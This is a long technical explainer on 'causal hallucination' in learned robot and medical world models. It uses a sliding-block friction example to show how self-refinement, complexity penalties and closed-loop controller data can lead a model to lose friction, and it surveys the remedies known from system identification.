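# Causal hallucination in learned world models: how repeated self-refinement can drift away from the laws of physics

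## World models, rollouts and retraining: the background

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. It takes what a robot's sensors have recorded so far and an action the robot might take, and predicts what would follow, such as a cup tipping over or the gripper closing on empty air. Engineers use these predictions to choose a robot's actions, to train its behaviour, and to test that behaviour before running it on real hardware.

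Most world models learn rules for how the world changes from recordings, rather than having the laws of motion written in, so they can get physics wrong in ways that a hand-written simulator would not. In *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) called one such failure "causal hallucination", in which the model's learned rules depart from the laws of physics while its predictions stay consistent with one another. They linked it to models that are repeatedly revised, partly on their own output.

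*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "world model" usually means a learned rule for how states follow one another in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while in computer vision it often means a generator of video or 3D scenes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the task-relevant parts of the environment will develop, given the history of an interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. A video generator can meet this definition, but realistic pictures don't establish that it has captured what a robot's actions do.

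Like a world model, a physics engine computes what happens next, but it uses equations that people wrote and starts from a state that someone supplies. A world model has to work out the state from camera images and other readings.

### Encoder, transition function, decoder

One camera image is rarely enough to predict what will happen next. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a closed drawer, which may be latched or free to slide. The drawer can look identical in both cases, but the same pull has different results. A still photograph of a moving block also doesn't show how fast the block is going.

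The encoder is the part of the model that compresses the recent history of observations and actions into a latent state, the model's internal summary of the situation. The latent state is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, and in most models training determines what each number stands for. A block's speed, for example, may be spread over many numbers and mixed with other information, rather than having a number of its own.

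The transition function takes the current latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. In symbols, with z for the latent state and a for the action:

z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t))

Some models return a single next state. Others return a probability distribution over next states, which helps when the cup might or might not tip. In both cases, f contains the model's physics, including any friction.

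The decoder turns a latent state back into something observable, such as a camera image. Wang and colleagues trace how the field came to treat it as optional. Early systems such as Deep Visual Foresight predicted future pixels directly. PlaNet then moved the prediction into a compact latent state and could plan without generating an image at every step, and MuZero planned well without ever reconstructing an observation. *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a recent world model for robot control, has no decoder at all. Many models predict other quantities from the latent state, such as reward.

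Keeping the parts separate makes faults easier to locate. According to *Physical AI*, a wrong texture on an object that moves correctly suggests a fault in the decoder, whereas a collision that should not have happened suggests a fault in the state or the transition function. These signs are not conclusive, because errors can spread from one part to another. Causal hallucination concerns the transition function, so a model could have it and still produce high-quality images.

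### The sliding block

Real world models have millions or billions of parameters, which makes it hard to see what any one of them is doing. A made-up example with a single parameter is easier to follow. A block slides along a table, and at every step its speed falls by 2% unless something pushes it:

v(t+1) = (1 − k)·v(t) + u(t)

Here v is the block's speed, u is the speed that a push adds during the step, and k = 0.02 is the friction. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds. The unit of speed is the root-mean-square speed in the recordings, so 1 is a typical speed. A sensor measures the speed at each step, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1.

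(A physicist would object that a real block on a dry table loses the same amount of speed every second, whatever its speed, and then stops. A loss proportional to speed is closer to a block on a film of oil. The advantage of this version is that one number, k, holds all of the friction.)

If nobody pushes the block, each step multiplies its speed by 0.98, so after n steps it keeps a fraction 0.98ⁿ of its starting speed. That is about 36% after one second (50 steps) and about 13% after two.

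In this example, the world model's latent state is one number, its estimate of v. The encoder computes that estimate from the noisy readings, and the estimate is more accurate with several readings because the noise partly averages out. The transition function is the equation above, with a learned value in place of the true k. The decoder uses the estimated speed as its prediction of the next sensor reading. Friction reduces a speed of 1 by 0.02 in a single step, which is a fifth of the typical error in a single reading.

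### Training on recorded data

The training data are recordings of an observation, the action that followed, the next observation, and so on. The training procedure encodes the history up to some moment, applies the transition function with the action the robot took, and compares the prediction with what the sensors recorded next. The prediction loss measures the gap, commonly as the average squared difference. The procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats these steps many times. For the block, it would adjust the learned k until the predicted readings matched the recorded ones as closely as possible.

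Models differ in where they compare the prediction with what actually happened. With a decoder, the training procedure can compare the predicted image with the real one. Without a decoder, it encodes the next observation and compares the result with the predicted latent state. In that case, an encoder that returned the same numbers for every image would make the prediction loss zero, but the model would be useless. LeWM, the model that *Σ-LeWM* builds on, therefore adds a second term to the loss to keep the latent states from collapsing together. Models that treat the state as uncertain often have a different extra term, which pulls the transition function's forecast toward the estimate the encoder makes after the next observation arrives.

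None of these terms encodes friction or any other physical law. Training uses only the recordings, and the model learns physics to the extent that doing so lowers the loss.

### Rollouts

Predicting more than one step ahead requires a starting state for each later step, but the real observations for those steps do not exist yet, so the model uses its own previous prediction instead. The transition function takes z(0) and the first action and returns z(1), then takes that predicted z(1) and the second action and returns z(2), and so on up to whatever horizon the engineer chooses. The resulting sequence is a rollout. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines it this way, as N nested applications of the one-step prediction.

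A rollout is much harder for a model than one-step prediction. During ordinary training, the model starts each prediction from real recorded data, a practice known as teacher forcing. In a rollout, the model receives real data only at the start, and the transition function then runs without it. *Physical AI* states that a low loss under teacher forcing does not establish that the model will stay stable when it runs on its own output.

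In the block example, a small one-step error leads to a large error over a rollout. Suppose the model has learned k = 0.01, half the true value. From a speed of 1, it predicts 0.99 for the next step, while the true speed is 0.98. This error of 0.01 is a tenth of the sensor noise, so it would be hard to notice in a single prediction. But over a rollout of fifty steps without a push, the model predicts that the block keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its speed, while the real block keeps 36%.

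Chu and colleagues use this difference to classify world models. A "predictor" is accurate one step ahead, with no guarantee beyond that. A "simulator" has to produce long rollouts that stay coherent, change correctly when the actions change, and obey the laws of the domain. They stress that none of these properties implies the others. A rollout can be coherent but unaffected by the robot's actions, or respond well to the actions but break a physical law.

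### What engineers do with a rollout

One use of a world model is planning. In *Σ-LeWM*, the encoder converts an image of the present situation and an image of the goal into latent states. The planner then samples many candidate sequences of actions, runs a rollout for each, and scores each sequence by how close its final latent state is to the goal's. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out only the first action or first few actions of the best sequence, then takes a new image and plans again. Replanning this often limits the damage from a bad rollout, but the accuracy of the transition function still limits the quality of each plan.

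Planning of this kind requires computation at every move. The alternative is to train a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions, ahead of time. The policy acts inside the world model, which predicts the consequences, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the policy more likely to repeat choices that led to good predicted outcomes. Dreamer is the best-known early example. In *Rollback* (2026), a robot policy trains inside a learned video model that predicts several camera views and the position of the robot's joints. In the video model, unlike in the physical world, the algorithm can return to an earlier moment, try a different action from there, and compare the outcomes.

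The third use is testing. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model for its driverless cars, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and lidar (laser distance) data, responds to the car's steering and braking, and can simulate events that almost never appear in recordings, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the surrounding traffic in a replayed recording doesn't respond to the car. In the company's closed-loop simulation, other vehicles do react, so engineers can test what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. Waymo concedes that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, and its announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated scenes follow the physics of real vehicles.

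Some evidence from robotics suggests that results from such tests hold on real robots. According to 爱范儿's *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026), the Chinese company X Square Robot ran several policies both in its world model WALL-SS and on real robots, and the policies that did well in the model often did well in reality. However, "often" is imprecise, and the tasks were short, with robots pouring water or tidying objects for up to a minute.

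### Self-evolution, and why developers want it

Self-evolution is the repeated revision of a world model after its initial training, in a loop that uses the model's own rollouts, feedback from the environment, or both. Each revised model then produces the rollouts for the next round. The term covers loops that vary considerably in how much real measurement they use. Revision doesn't always involve retraining. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave all the model's parameters unchanged and revise only a written memory that the model uses.

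The main attraction is that real experience is hard to collect. *Physical AI* describes DROID, a data-collection effort in which 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to gather 76,000 robot trajectories. In work on NVIDIA's GR00T N1 robot model, a conventional simulator produced 780,000 in 11 hours. Physical trials also break things. World Labs says in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that failures on hardware are slow to identify and costly to recover from. The company develops simulations for robot training, so it has an interest in saying this, but few roboticists would disagree. Other trials are too dangerous to run at all, such as having a truck cut across three lanes of a real motorway a thousand times to see how a driverless car responds. Chen and Zhu make the same point about medicine, where a doctor can't try a treatment on a patient and then undo it.

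The other reason is that the world changes after training ends. A frozen model keeps predicting the environment it learned from, which is why Zhang and colleagues say a deployed model has to adapt. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds that a humanoid robot in somebody's home will have no engineer there to retune its model when the surroundings change.

Systems differ in how much real data they use during refinement. *Rollback* keeps feeding real robot trajectories into its world model while the policy trains inside it, so there is some chance that a real measurement will contradict a wrong prediction. In GenRL, by contrast, Chen and Zhu say that agents refine both their policies and their representations of the world entirely through imagined experience. If the block's world model had learned k = 0.01 and was then refined this way, every new rollout would show the block keeping 61%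 of its speed after a second, and no measurement from the real table would correct the error.

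## What causal hallucination means

### The definition and its parts

In one paragraph of their survey, Chen and Zhu define causal hallucination as the state of a model whose transition function has diverged from the laws of physics. They argue that a model that keeps revising itself without firm constraints can amplify its own errors until it settles on states that are "internally consistent yet physically impossible", a process they call ontological drift. Their example is a model that stops accounting for friction because doing so lowers its prediction error.

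The sliding block shows that a model can be internally consistent and still get the physics wrong. Suppose the learned friction has fallen to zero, so the model predicts that an unpushed block keeps its speed forever. Predicting 25 steps and then another 25 gives the same result as predicting 50 at once, and no rollout contradicts any other. The same is true of a model with k = 0.01 and of one with the correct k = 0.02. A self-evolution loop that only compared rollouts with each other could not distinguish these three models.

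The term "physically impossible" is more awkward. A block that glides forever at constant speed obeys Newton's first law. Physics predicts this motion on a frictionless table, but it can't happen on this table, which has friction. For the friction example to count, "the laws of physics" has to mean how the actual environment behaves, including its particular amount of friction.

Chen and Zhu assert that self-evolution can lead to causal hallucination, but their survey includes no experiment in which a model loses friction over rounds of refinement, and no derivation showing that it should. They also assert that causal hallucination makes a model "mathematically invalid for control", which is too strong. Suppose a robot has to keep the block at a speed of 1, using the frictionless model. If it plans a full second ahead and doesn't measure the speed along the way, it never pushes and the block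 slows to 0.36, so the model is useless for this approach. If it instead measures the speed at every step and replans, it pushes enough to make up the measured shortfall, and the speed settles at 1/1.02, or about 0.98 (ignoring sensor noise), which is only 2% below the target.

### Wrong pictures and wrong dynamics

Elsewhere in the survey, Chen and Zhu divide the errors of world models into two kinds. Perceptual hallucinations are faults of appearance, such as blurred textures or inconsistent lighting, which they consider merely aesthetic. Dynamical hallucinations are plausible-looking videos that break a law, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it or a tumour that shrinks without treatment. They don't explain how dynamical and causal hallucination relate, but the most natural reading is that a dynamical hallucination is an event in one rollout, while causal hallucination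 is a lasting fault in the transition function that can produce many such events.

The fault can also produce rollouts that look normal. A glass that breaks too early is easy to spot, but a block that slides a little too far looks fine on video.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses the word "perceptual" for errors more serious than visual flaws. In one of its examples, the encoder and decoder reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a different maze from the training data. A robot relying on that reconstruction could plan its route around the wrong walls. The paper's other two categories are predictions that ignore the action and rollouts that diverge into implausible events.

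In medicine, Chen and Zhu replace the laws of physics with clinical constraints: the ranges of blood pressure and oxygen that a body can survive, the rules for how drugs spread and act, and the usual course of a disease. A "clinical hallucination" is a predicted trajectory that violates the body's limits, and their example is again the tumour that shrinks by itself. Doctors have documented tumours that shrank without treatment, though very rarely, so a model that predicted this at the true rate would be correct, while one that predicted it for every tenth patient would be wrong. Telling the two models apart requires comparing probabilities rather than checking a list of forbidden events.

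### What happens when someone sets the action

The comparison needs the true probability of each outcome when someone sets the action from outside. Causal inference writes this as

P(s′ | h, do(a))

where h is the history so far, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, define a causal world model as one that approximates this kind of distribution, with the current state in place of the history.

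The "do" is there because recordings only show what happened after somebody chose a for their own reasons, which can differ from what happens when a is imposed. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an agent that walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. In the recordings, the agent could see which bear it had met, so it mostly hugged teddy bears and ran from grizzlies. A model that predicts the reward from the actions alone, without the bear, fits these recordings by learning that going to the forest and hugging earns almost 1. But an agent that commits to hugging in advance earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. If staying at home earns 0.6, a planner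 that uses this model will wrongly choose the forest.

The same thing can happen with patients. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example in which one treatment has the better recovery rate in the records but the worse rate when doctors assign it regardless of circumstances. This happens because the patients who received the two treatments in the records differed to begin with.

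Often the two questions have the same answer. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that this holds under a few assumptions, two of which matter most in practice. The recorded history must contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and the recordings must include the actions the model will face. Hidden properties such as the block's mass or friction make the model's predictions less certain, but they mislead it only if whoever chose the actions had information about them that the history lacks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots meet the conditions. Models trained on videos of people generally don't, because another model has to guess the actions.

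When the conditions fail, more recordings of the same kind may not help. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that two environments can generate identical recordings but respond differently to an action. This happens either because the action never occurs in the recordings or because the recorded history omits something that affected both the choice of action and its outcome. A model could match such recordings perfectly and still be wrong about one of the environments.

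Yu and colleagues turn the comparison into a number, which they call interventional prediction error:

IPE = average over (h, a) in Q of d(predicted outcome, real outcome under do(a))

Here a can be a whole sequence of actions, and Q is the chosen collection of histories and action sequences. The distance d covers only the features that matter for the task, such as where objects end up and whether they touch. Yu and colleagues also want developers to declare a "decision contract", which states a model's intended tasks, policies, actions, time horizon and use. That would largely settle what belongs in Q.

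With these pieces, an engineer could test Chen and Zhu's idea. A model has causal hallucination over a range Q if its predictions are consistent with one another but differ systematically from what the actions in Q would actually cause, by more than the intended use can tolerate.

This version also helps with a medical worry that Chen and Zhu raise separately, that a model trained on biased records could predict worse outcomes for underrepresented groups because of unequal care, not physiology, and that self-evolution would then reinforce the bias. For example, a poor prognosis could lead doctors to treat a patient less, the patient could do badly as a result, and training on that outcome could then reinforce the prediction. Chen and Zhu give no data on how often any of this occurs. The model's prediction is wrong, and a causal hallucination, if the question is how these patients would do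 under the same care as everyone else. It may be accurate as a forecast of what will happen while the unequal care continues, but then the problem is the care, which adding physics or physiology to the model won't fix. Chen and Zhu ask for "normative alignment" alongside physical constraints for this sort of reason.

### Two neighbouring definitions

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting and correcting hallucinated latent states, defines hallucination for one prediction at a time. A predicted next state is a hallucination if it has negligible probability under the environment's true transition, "regardless of its prediction error". The paper distinguishes states that no action could have produced, such as one in which an agent has passed through a wall, from states that only a different action could have produced.

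A model that leaves out friction predicts the wrong outcome for an action. From a speed of 1 with no push, it predicts a next speed of 1, but the true next speed is 0.98. A speed of 1 is possible, since a push of 0.02 would have produced it, so the only mistake is pairing that speed with no push. Chen and Zhu's own example is therefore a possible state with the wrong cause, although their talk of impossible states suggests errors like walking through walls.

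MEND's definition also needs a tolerance. MEND's two test environments are deterministic mazes, where only one next state can follow from a given state and action. If the definition is taken literally, even a slightly inexact prediction has zero probability there, so the experimenters have to decide how large an error counts as a hallucination.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests language models, not learned physics simulators. It uses grid worlds, chess positions and computer terminals where the experimenters know every fact, and counts a model's observable claim as a hallucination if it is false in that world. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what it could directly see and 25.3% of questions about cause and effect. This gives some support for separating errors of perception from errors of dynamics, though answering questions about a grid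 is very different from predicting friction.

HalluWorld takes its definition of hallucination from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by many of the same people. They note that a language model with an excellent internal world model could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements, and that one with a poor internal world model could avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Chen and Zhu's term would apply to the second model even when it declined to answer, because the term describes the transition function, not what the model tells a user.

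### Hard cases

Suppose engineers use the frictionless model only on ice, where the block loses 0.02% of its speed per step. After a second, the real block still has 99% of its speed, and the model predicts 100%. That is accurate enough for most purposes, although the model would be badly wrong on the table. The philosopher James Woodward, quoted in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), calls invariance under interventions "a relative matter", and Rezende and colleagues call a model causally correct only with respect to a stated set of interventions. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* applies the same principle to oversight, calling for whoever deploys a system to validate its learned environment for the intended use. That validation has to cover the time horizon too, because after a minute on the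 ice the real block is down to about 55% of its speed, and the model still predicts 100%. Someone also has to check that the block is still on ice. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes this point about driverless cars, which must keep checking whether the conditions that engineers validated them for still hold.

A model with k = 0.01 has the right friction law but the wrong coefficient. Its predictions would be correct on a more slippery table, but on this one its one-second rollouts are far too fast, so over that range it counts as a causal hallucination. A model with k = 0.0199 is also wrong, but after a second it predicts 36.6% of the starting speed against a true 36.4%, which is too small an error to count. A wrong coefficient and a missing law equally mislead a robot that relies on the prediction, but it may still be useful to tell them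 apart, since a wrong coefficient is probably easier to repair.

A model's predictions may be right for the wrong reasons. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further, on a small dataset, to output the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily, but its force predictions were poor and implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed with the data they used. This is evidence about how the model generalises to a new task, but it doesn't directly show how the model had been predicting the orbits.

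Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, fixed some problems with that setup and found that the length of history available to the transformer determined what it learned. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler might have. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's force. For an undisturbed planet, both methods can give the right answer, and neither is a causal hallucination over that range. If an asteroid knocks the planet onto a new course, the force-based method needs only a couple of positions from after the collision, while the other method is still fitting an ellipse that the planet has left. Under the interventional definition, a model's method matters only when Q includes a situation where it affects the answer, which is a good argument for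 putting collisions in Q.

A model may also produce a bad rollout despite having the right law. If the encoder estimates the block's speed as 1.1 when it is really 1, a perfect transition function will predict 0.40 after a second instead of 0.36. The rollout is correct for a slightly faster block, and the fault is in the encoder. But if the transition function works well on ordinary states and fails on strange ones that only its own rollouts reach, the function itself is wrong on those states, and this is causal hallucination as long as Q includes them. This is true even if another part of the system could output the correct law, because the planner uses the rollout.

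Interventional prediction error, as defined above, includes ordinary random error, which should not count as causal hallucination. A perfect model of a fair coin will disagree with the real coin on half of all tosses, even though its probabilities are exactly right. The comparison must therefore be between distributions, or at least between averages over many trials. In any single reading of the block, sensor noise hides the one-step error from using k = 0.01. Averaging 2,500 readings of the same situation reduces the noise to 0.002, while the error from the wrong friction remains 0.01.

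### Right goals and wrong beliefs

Chen and Zhu call the drift a "misalignment" between the model's representation and the causal structure of its environment. In AI safety, misalignment usually means that a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Causal hallucination doesn't require that. For example, a robot might have the task of sliding a cup across a table to someone. If its model no longer accounts for friction, the robot pushes too gently and the cup stops short. If its model overestimates friction, the robot pushes too hard and the cup goes off the edge. In both cases the robot pursues the intended goal but acts on wrong predictions.

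*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* makes the same distinction between errors in a model's representation of the world, poor plans, and badly designed incentives. The distinction matters when deciding what to repair. Changing the robot's reward would not prevent the mistake with the cup, because the reward was already correct. A better planner might not help either, since it would still choose a push based on the model's incorrect representation of the table.

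Whether "alignment failure" is the right name for this is debatable. An engineer who designs a bridge using the wrong figure for the strength of steel has made a mistake, but nobody would call the engineer misaligned. The argument for the name is that developers want a system to do what they intend, which requires both correct goals and roughly correct beliefs about consequences. Hansen and Wang point out that an unnoticed error in a rollout becomes an unnoticed error in a decision. The person whose cup is on the floor also can't tell from that alone whether the system's goals or its beliefs were wrong. Goals and beliefs are also harder to separate in models that predict reward as well as the next state, because an error in the predicted reward makes the agent pursue the wrong thing.

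The Medical World Model (MeWM), a system for planning cancer treatment that Chen and Zhu discuss, separates its parts more clearly. One module proposes treatments, another simulates how the tumour responds, and a third scores the result by expected survival. The score can be exactly what the patient and doctor want, but if the simulator is wrong about what a drug does, the search for the longest survival will recommend the wrong drug. Comparing the recommendations with what doctors prescribed won't rule out this error. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) notes that MeWM's agreement with recorded treatments may show that it has captured local practice, but not that the practice is best for the patient.

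## How minimising prediction error can remove friction from a model

In Chen and Zhu's example, a model forgets friction because doing so lowers its prediction error. With enough varied data, it is keeping friction that lowers the error. Suppose each training example for the sliding block consists of the exact speed at one step, the push, and a noisy sensor reading at the next step. (A real model also has to estimate the starting speed, which adds errors of its own.) A model with learned friction k′ then has an average squared error of

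loss(k′) = 0.01 + (k′ − 0.02)²

The 0.01 is the variance of the sensor noise, which no model can predict. The second term is the squared error in the friction, multiplied by the average squared speed, which is 1 in the block's units. The loss is lowest at k′ = 0.02, the true value.

This formula describes the average over unlimited data, but in a small dataset chance also affects the fit. With 50 examples, the best-fitting k′ typically differs from the true value by about 0.014. In about 24% of such datasets, a model with no friction has a lower error on the recordings than a model with the correct friction. With 1,000 examples, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) saw a similar pattern in a toy system in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted an ordinary model to data from three policies and got three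 different answers with few samples, but the answers converged as the number of samples grew.

More data can correct this kind of chance error. But a model can also omit friction for systematic reasons, even when every recording is real. The training procedure may favour simple models, or the robot's controller may hide the friction in the recordings.

### A preference for simple models

Leaving friction out adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the one-step loss, which is 4% of the noise floor of 0.01. But if a speed of 1 means one metre per second, the frictionless model predicts that an unpushed block will travel 1.0 m in 50 steps, while the real block travels 0.64 m.

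Engineers penalise complexity because unnecessary parameters fit noise. Tomar and colleagues predicted the motion of a simulated humanoid's knee more accurately when they hid the inputs that probably had nothing to do with the knee. But a penalty on complexity also applies to real effects that are small.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for choosing between statistical models, shows how this works. It keeps an extra parameter only if the parameter improves the fit by more than ln N, where N is the number of observations. When the noise level is known, the improvement is the reduction in total squared error divided by the noise variance. For friction, the expected improvement is

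N × 0.0004/0.01 + 1 = 0.04N + 1

The 1 is there because any free parameter fits some of the noise. With 50 observations, the expected gain is about 3 and the BIC penalty is ln 50, or 3.9. With 1,000, the expected gain is about 41 and the penalty is only 6.9. The gain varies between datasets, so BIC drops friction from the model for about 71% of datasets with 50 observations, about half of those with 120, and about one in 10,000 of those with 1,000. The related Akaike information criterion has a penalty of 2 per parameter whatever the size of the dataset, and would drop friction for only about half of the datasets with 50 observations.

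With BIC, more data solves the problem, because the gain grows in proportion to N and the penalty grows only as the logarithm of N. In neural network training, the engineer often adds a fixed penalty to the average loss, and this penalty doesn't shrink relative to the loss as data accumulate. If the penalty for having a friction term is more than 0.0004, training removes friction whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. If only one recording in fifty involves a sliding object, leaving out friction adds just 0.000008 to the average loss, so any penalty above that removes it.

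A fixed penalty can remove friction or only reduce it, depending on the penalty's form. Weight decay, probably the most common, adds a multiple λ of the squared parameters to the loss. For the block, the learned friction becomes k′ = 0.02/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.0001, this is 0.01% too low, an error too small to notice. An all-or-nothing penalty is more dangerous. WhatIf, Yang and colleagues' world model for robotic manipulation, gives each possible influence of one object on another a gate that training can shut completely, to keep the network of influences sparse. If training wrongly shut the gate between a block and a table, the model would lose the friction between them.

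Removing friction this way also depends on scoring the model one step at a time. Suppose the 50 readings come from a single slide without pushes, starting at a speed of 1, and the training procedure compares them with one 50-step rollout. The frictionless model's errors then grow with every step. The gain from including friction rises from about 3 to about 870, while the penalty stays at 3.9, so selection by BIC would almost never remove friction.

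### A controller that hides friction

Suppose that in every recording, a controller keeps the block moving by pushing with u = 0.02·v. Each push replaces exactly the speed that friction removes, so the speed stays constant. Suppose also that the model has to learn what a push does, as it would if it received motor commands. It now has two parameters, the friction k′ and the push effect b′, whose true value is 1:

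v(t+1) = (1 − k′)·v(t) + b′·u(t)

Since u is always 0.02·v, the prediction simplifies to

v(t+1) = (1 − k′ + 0.02·b′)·v(t)

This is correct whenever k′ = 0.02·b′. The true pair satisfies the equation, but so do infinitely many others, including "there is no friction and pushes do nothing". The models come apart only when the pushes stop. From a speed of 1, they predict:

| Friction k′ | Push effect b′ | Speed after one second with the controller on | Speed after one second with no pushes |
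|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.02 (true) | 1 (true) | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

In one solution, the block even speeds up by itself and pushes slow it down (k′ = −0.02, b′ = −1). All of these models have a loss of exactly 0.01 on the recordings, and more recordings from the same controller won't separate them, whether they are used for training or held out for testing.

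The solution that training finds depends on where it starts. Gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If both parameters start at zero, the predictions are already as good as they can get, so the parameters stay there, apart from small shifts caused by sensor noise at right angles to the line of equally good solutions. Starting near zero is quite natural for a model that predicts the change in speed, since with small initial parameters it begins by predicting almost no change. If training instead starts from k′ = 0 and b′ = 1, gradient descent ends up almost exactly at the true friction. An engineer who already knows how a push affects the speed can therefore recover the friction from these recordings.

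Weight decay makes the problem much worse. All the solutions fit equally well, so even a tiny penalty is enough to pull the parameters towards zero. Suppose a model starts with the correct friction and push effect, and an engineer keeps training it on this controller's data with λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) of 0.1. Both parameters then halve about every 35,000 updates, while the error on the recordings stays almost the same. This is the closest the block example comes to Chen and Zhu's description, because the model loses friction that it had learned, although its prediction error doesn't fall as a result.

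### What control engineers know about this

In control engineering, building a model from measurements is called system identification, and doing so while a controller is running is called closed-loop identification. It is often unavoidable, because a factory can't always switch off its controllers for an experiment. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give an example with the same structure as the controlled block:

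y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + e(t), with u(t) = g·y(t)

Here y is the output, u is the input, e is a random disturbance and g is the controller's gain. Replacing a with a + γg and b with b + γ gives the same fit for any number γ. For the block, a = −0.98, b = 1 and g = 0.02, so choosing γ = −1 gives a = −1 and b = 0, which is the model in which neither friction nor pushing has any effect.

They point out that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help, whereas knowing *a* does. They also show that an engineer generally can't tell from the recordings whether the estimated model is right. This is a serious practical problem because a wrong model can have the low prediction error the engineer hopes to see.

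One remedy is to change the controller partway through. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through a version with two gains and finds a unique solution whenever they differ. For the block, suppose the controller uses 0.02·v for half of the recordings and 0.03·v for the other half. In the second half, the speed grows by 1% per step. The two halves give two equations:

k′ − 0.02·b′ = 0

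k′ − 0.03·b′ = −0.01

The only solution is k′ = 0.02 and b′ = 1.

The other remedy is to add a probing signal to the controller's output. The signal has to be varied enough, and the technical term for this is "persistently exciting". According to the definition in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025), a signal d is persistently exciting of order n if the matrix

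E[φφᵀ], with φ = (d(t−1), …, d(t−n))

is positive definite. In other words, no fixed weighted sum of n consecutive values is always zero, unless all the weights are zero. A constant signal has order 1 only, because subtracting each value from the next always gives zero. A signal set by independent coin flips, +1 or −1 at each step, is persistently exciting of every order. More complicated systems need a higher order. Gustavsson and colleagues prove for linear systems that if every input has its own independent probing signal, exciting to any finite order, the system is identifiable whatever linear feedback the controller uses.

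Separating friction from the effect of the pushes depends on how much the recorded pushes vary when the speed is the same. Suppose bumps in the table keep changing the block's speed. The controller's pushes then vary too, but each push is still 0.02 times the speed, so the two effects remain impossible to separate.

Feedback is not always an obstacle, either. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derive the exact conditions under which a fixed, noise-free linear controller leaves a system identifiable without any probing signal. On the bumpy table, for example, a controller that reacted one step late would be enough, because the push would then depend on the previous speed instead of the current one. Feedback can even help. Gustavsson and colleagues calculate that the most informative experiment on a simple system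 with a limit on how much its output may vary combines feedback with random inputs. The controller steadies the output, so the random inputs can be larger without exceeding the limit.

The model also has to describe the noise properly. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) include a dataset of 10,000 measurements from a controlled system with a recorded reference signal (the target that the controller follows). Fitting a model with the correct structure for the system but no noise model gives a result very different from the true system, while including a suitable noise model gives a very close match from the same data.

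### How much randomness is enough

For the block, suppose the controller adds a random push w to its usual one, so that u = 0.02·v + w, and w has a standard deviation of s. A model with k′ = 0.02·b′ now has a loss of

0.01 + s²·(1 − b′)²

Only the true model, with b′ = 1, reaches the noise floor. If s is 0.02, the size of the ordinary push at a typical speed, the frictionless model's loss is 0.0104. This is 4% above that floor, the same percentage as before by coincidence.

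In principle, any amount of randomness restores identifiability, but small amounts don't help much in practice. With s = 0.02, estimating the push effect to within about 10% takes 2,500 observations, or 50 seconds of recording. With s = 0.002, it takes 250,000 observations, or about 83 minutes. Training is also slow even with s = 0.02 and unlimited data. Plain gradient descent from zero at a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 8,700 updates to get halfway to the true values, so an engineer who stops early will get a model with too little friction.

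The weight decay that changed the learned friction by 0.01% on ordinary data also lowers it much more here. With λ = 0.0001 and s = 0.02, training settles at a friction of about 0.016, which is 20% too low. With s = 0.002, it settles below 0.001, which is almost no friction. The model can therefore lose friction even when the controller isn't perfectly predictable.

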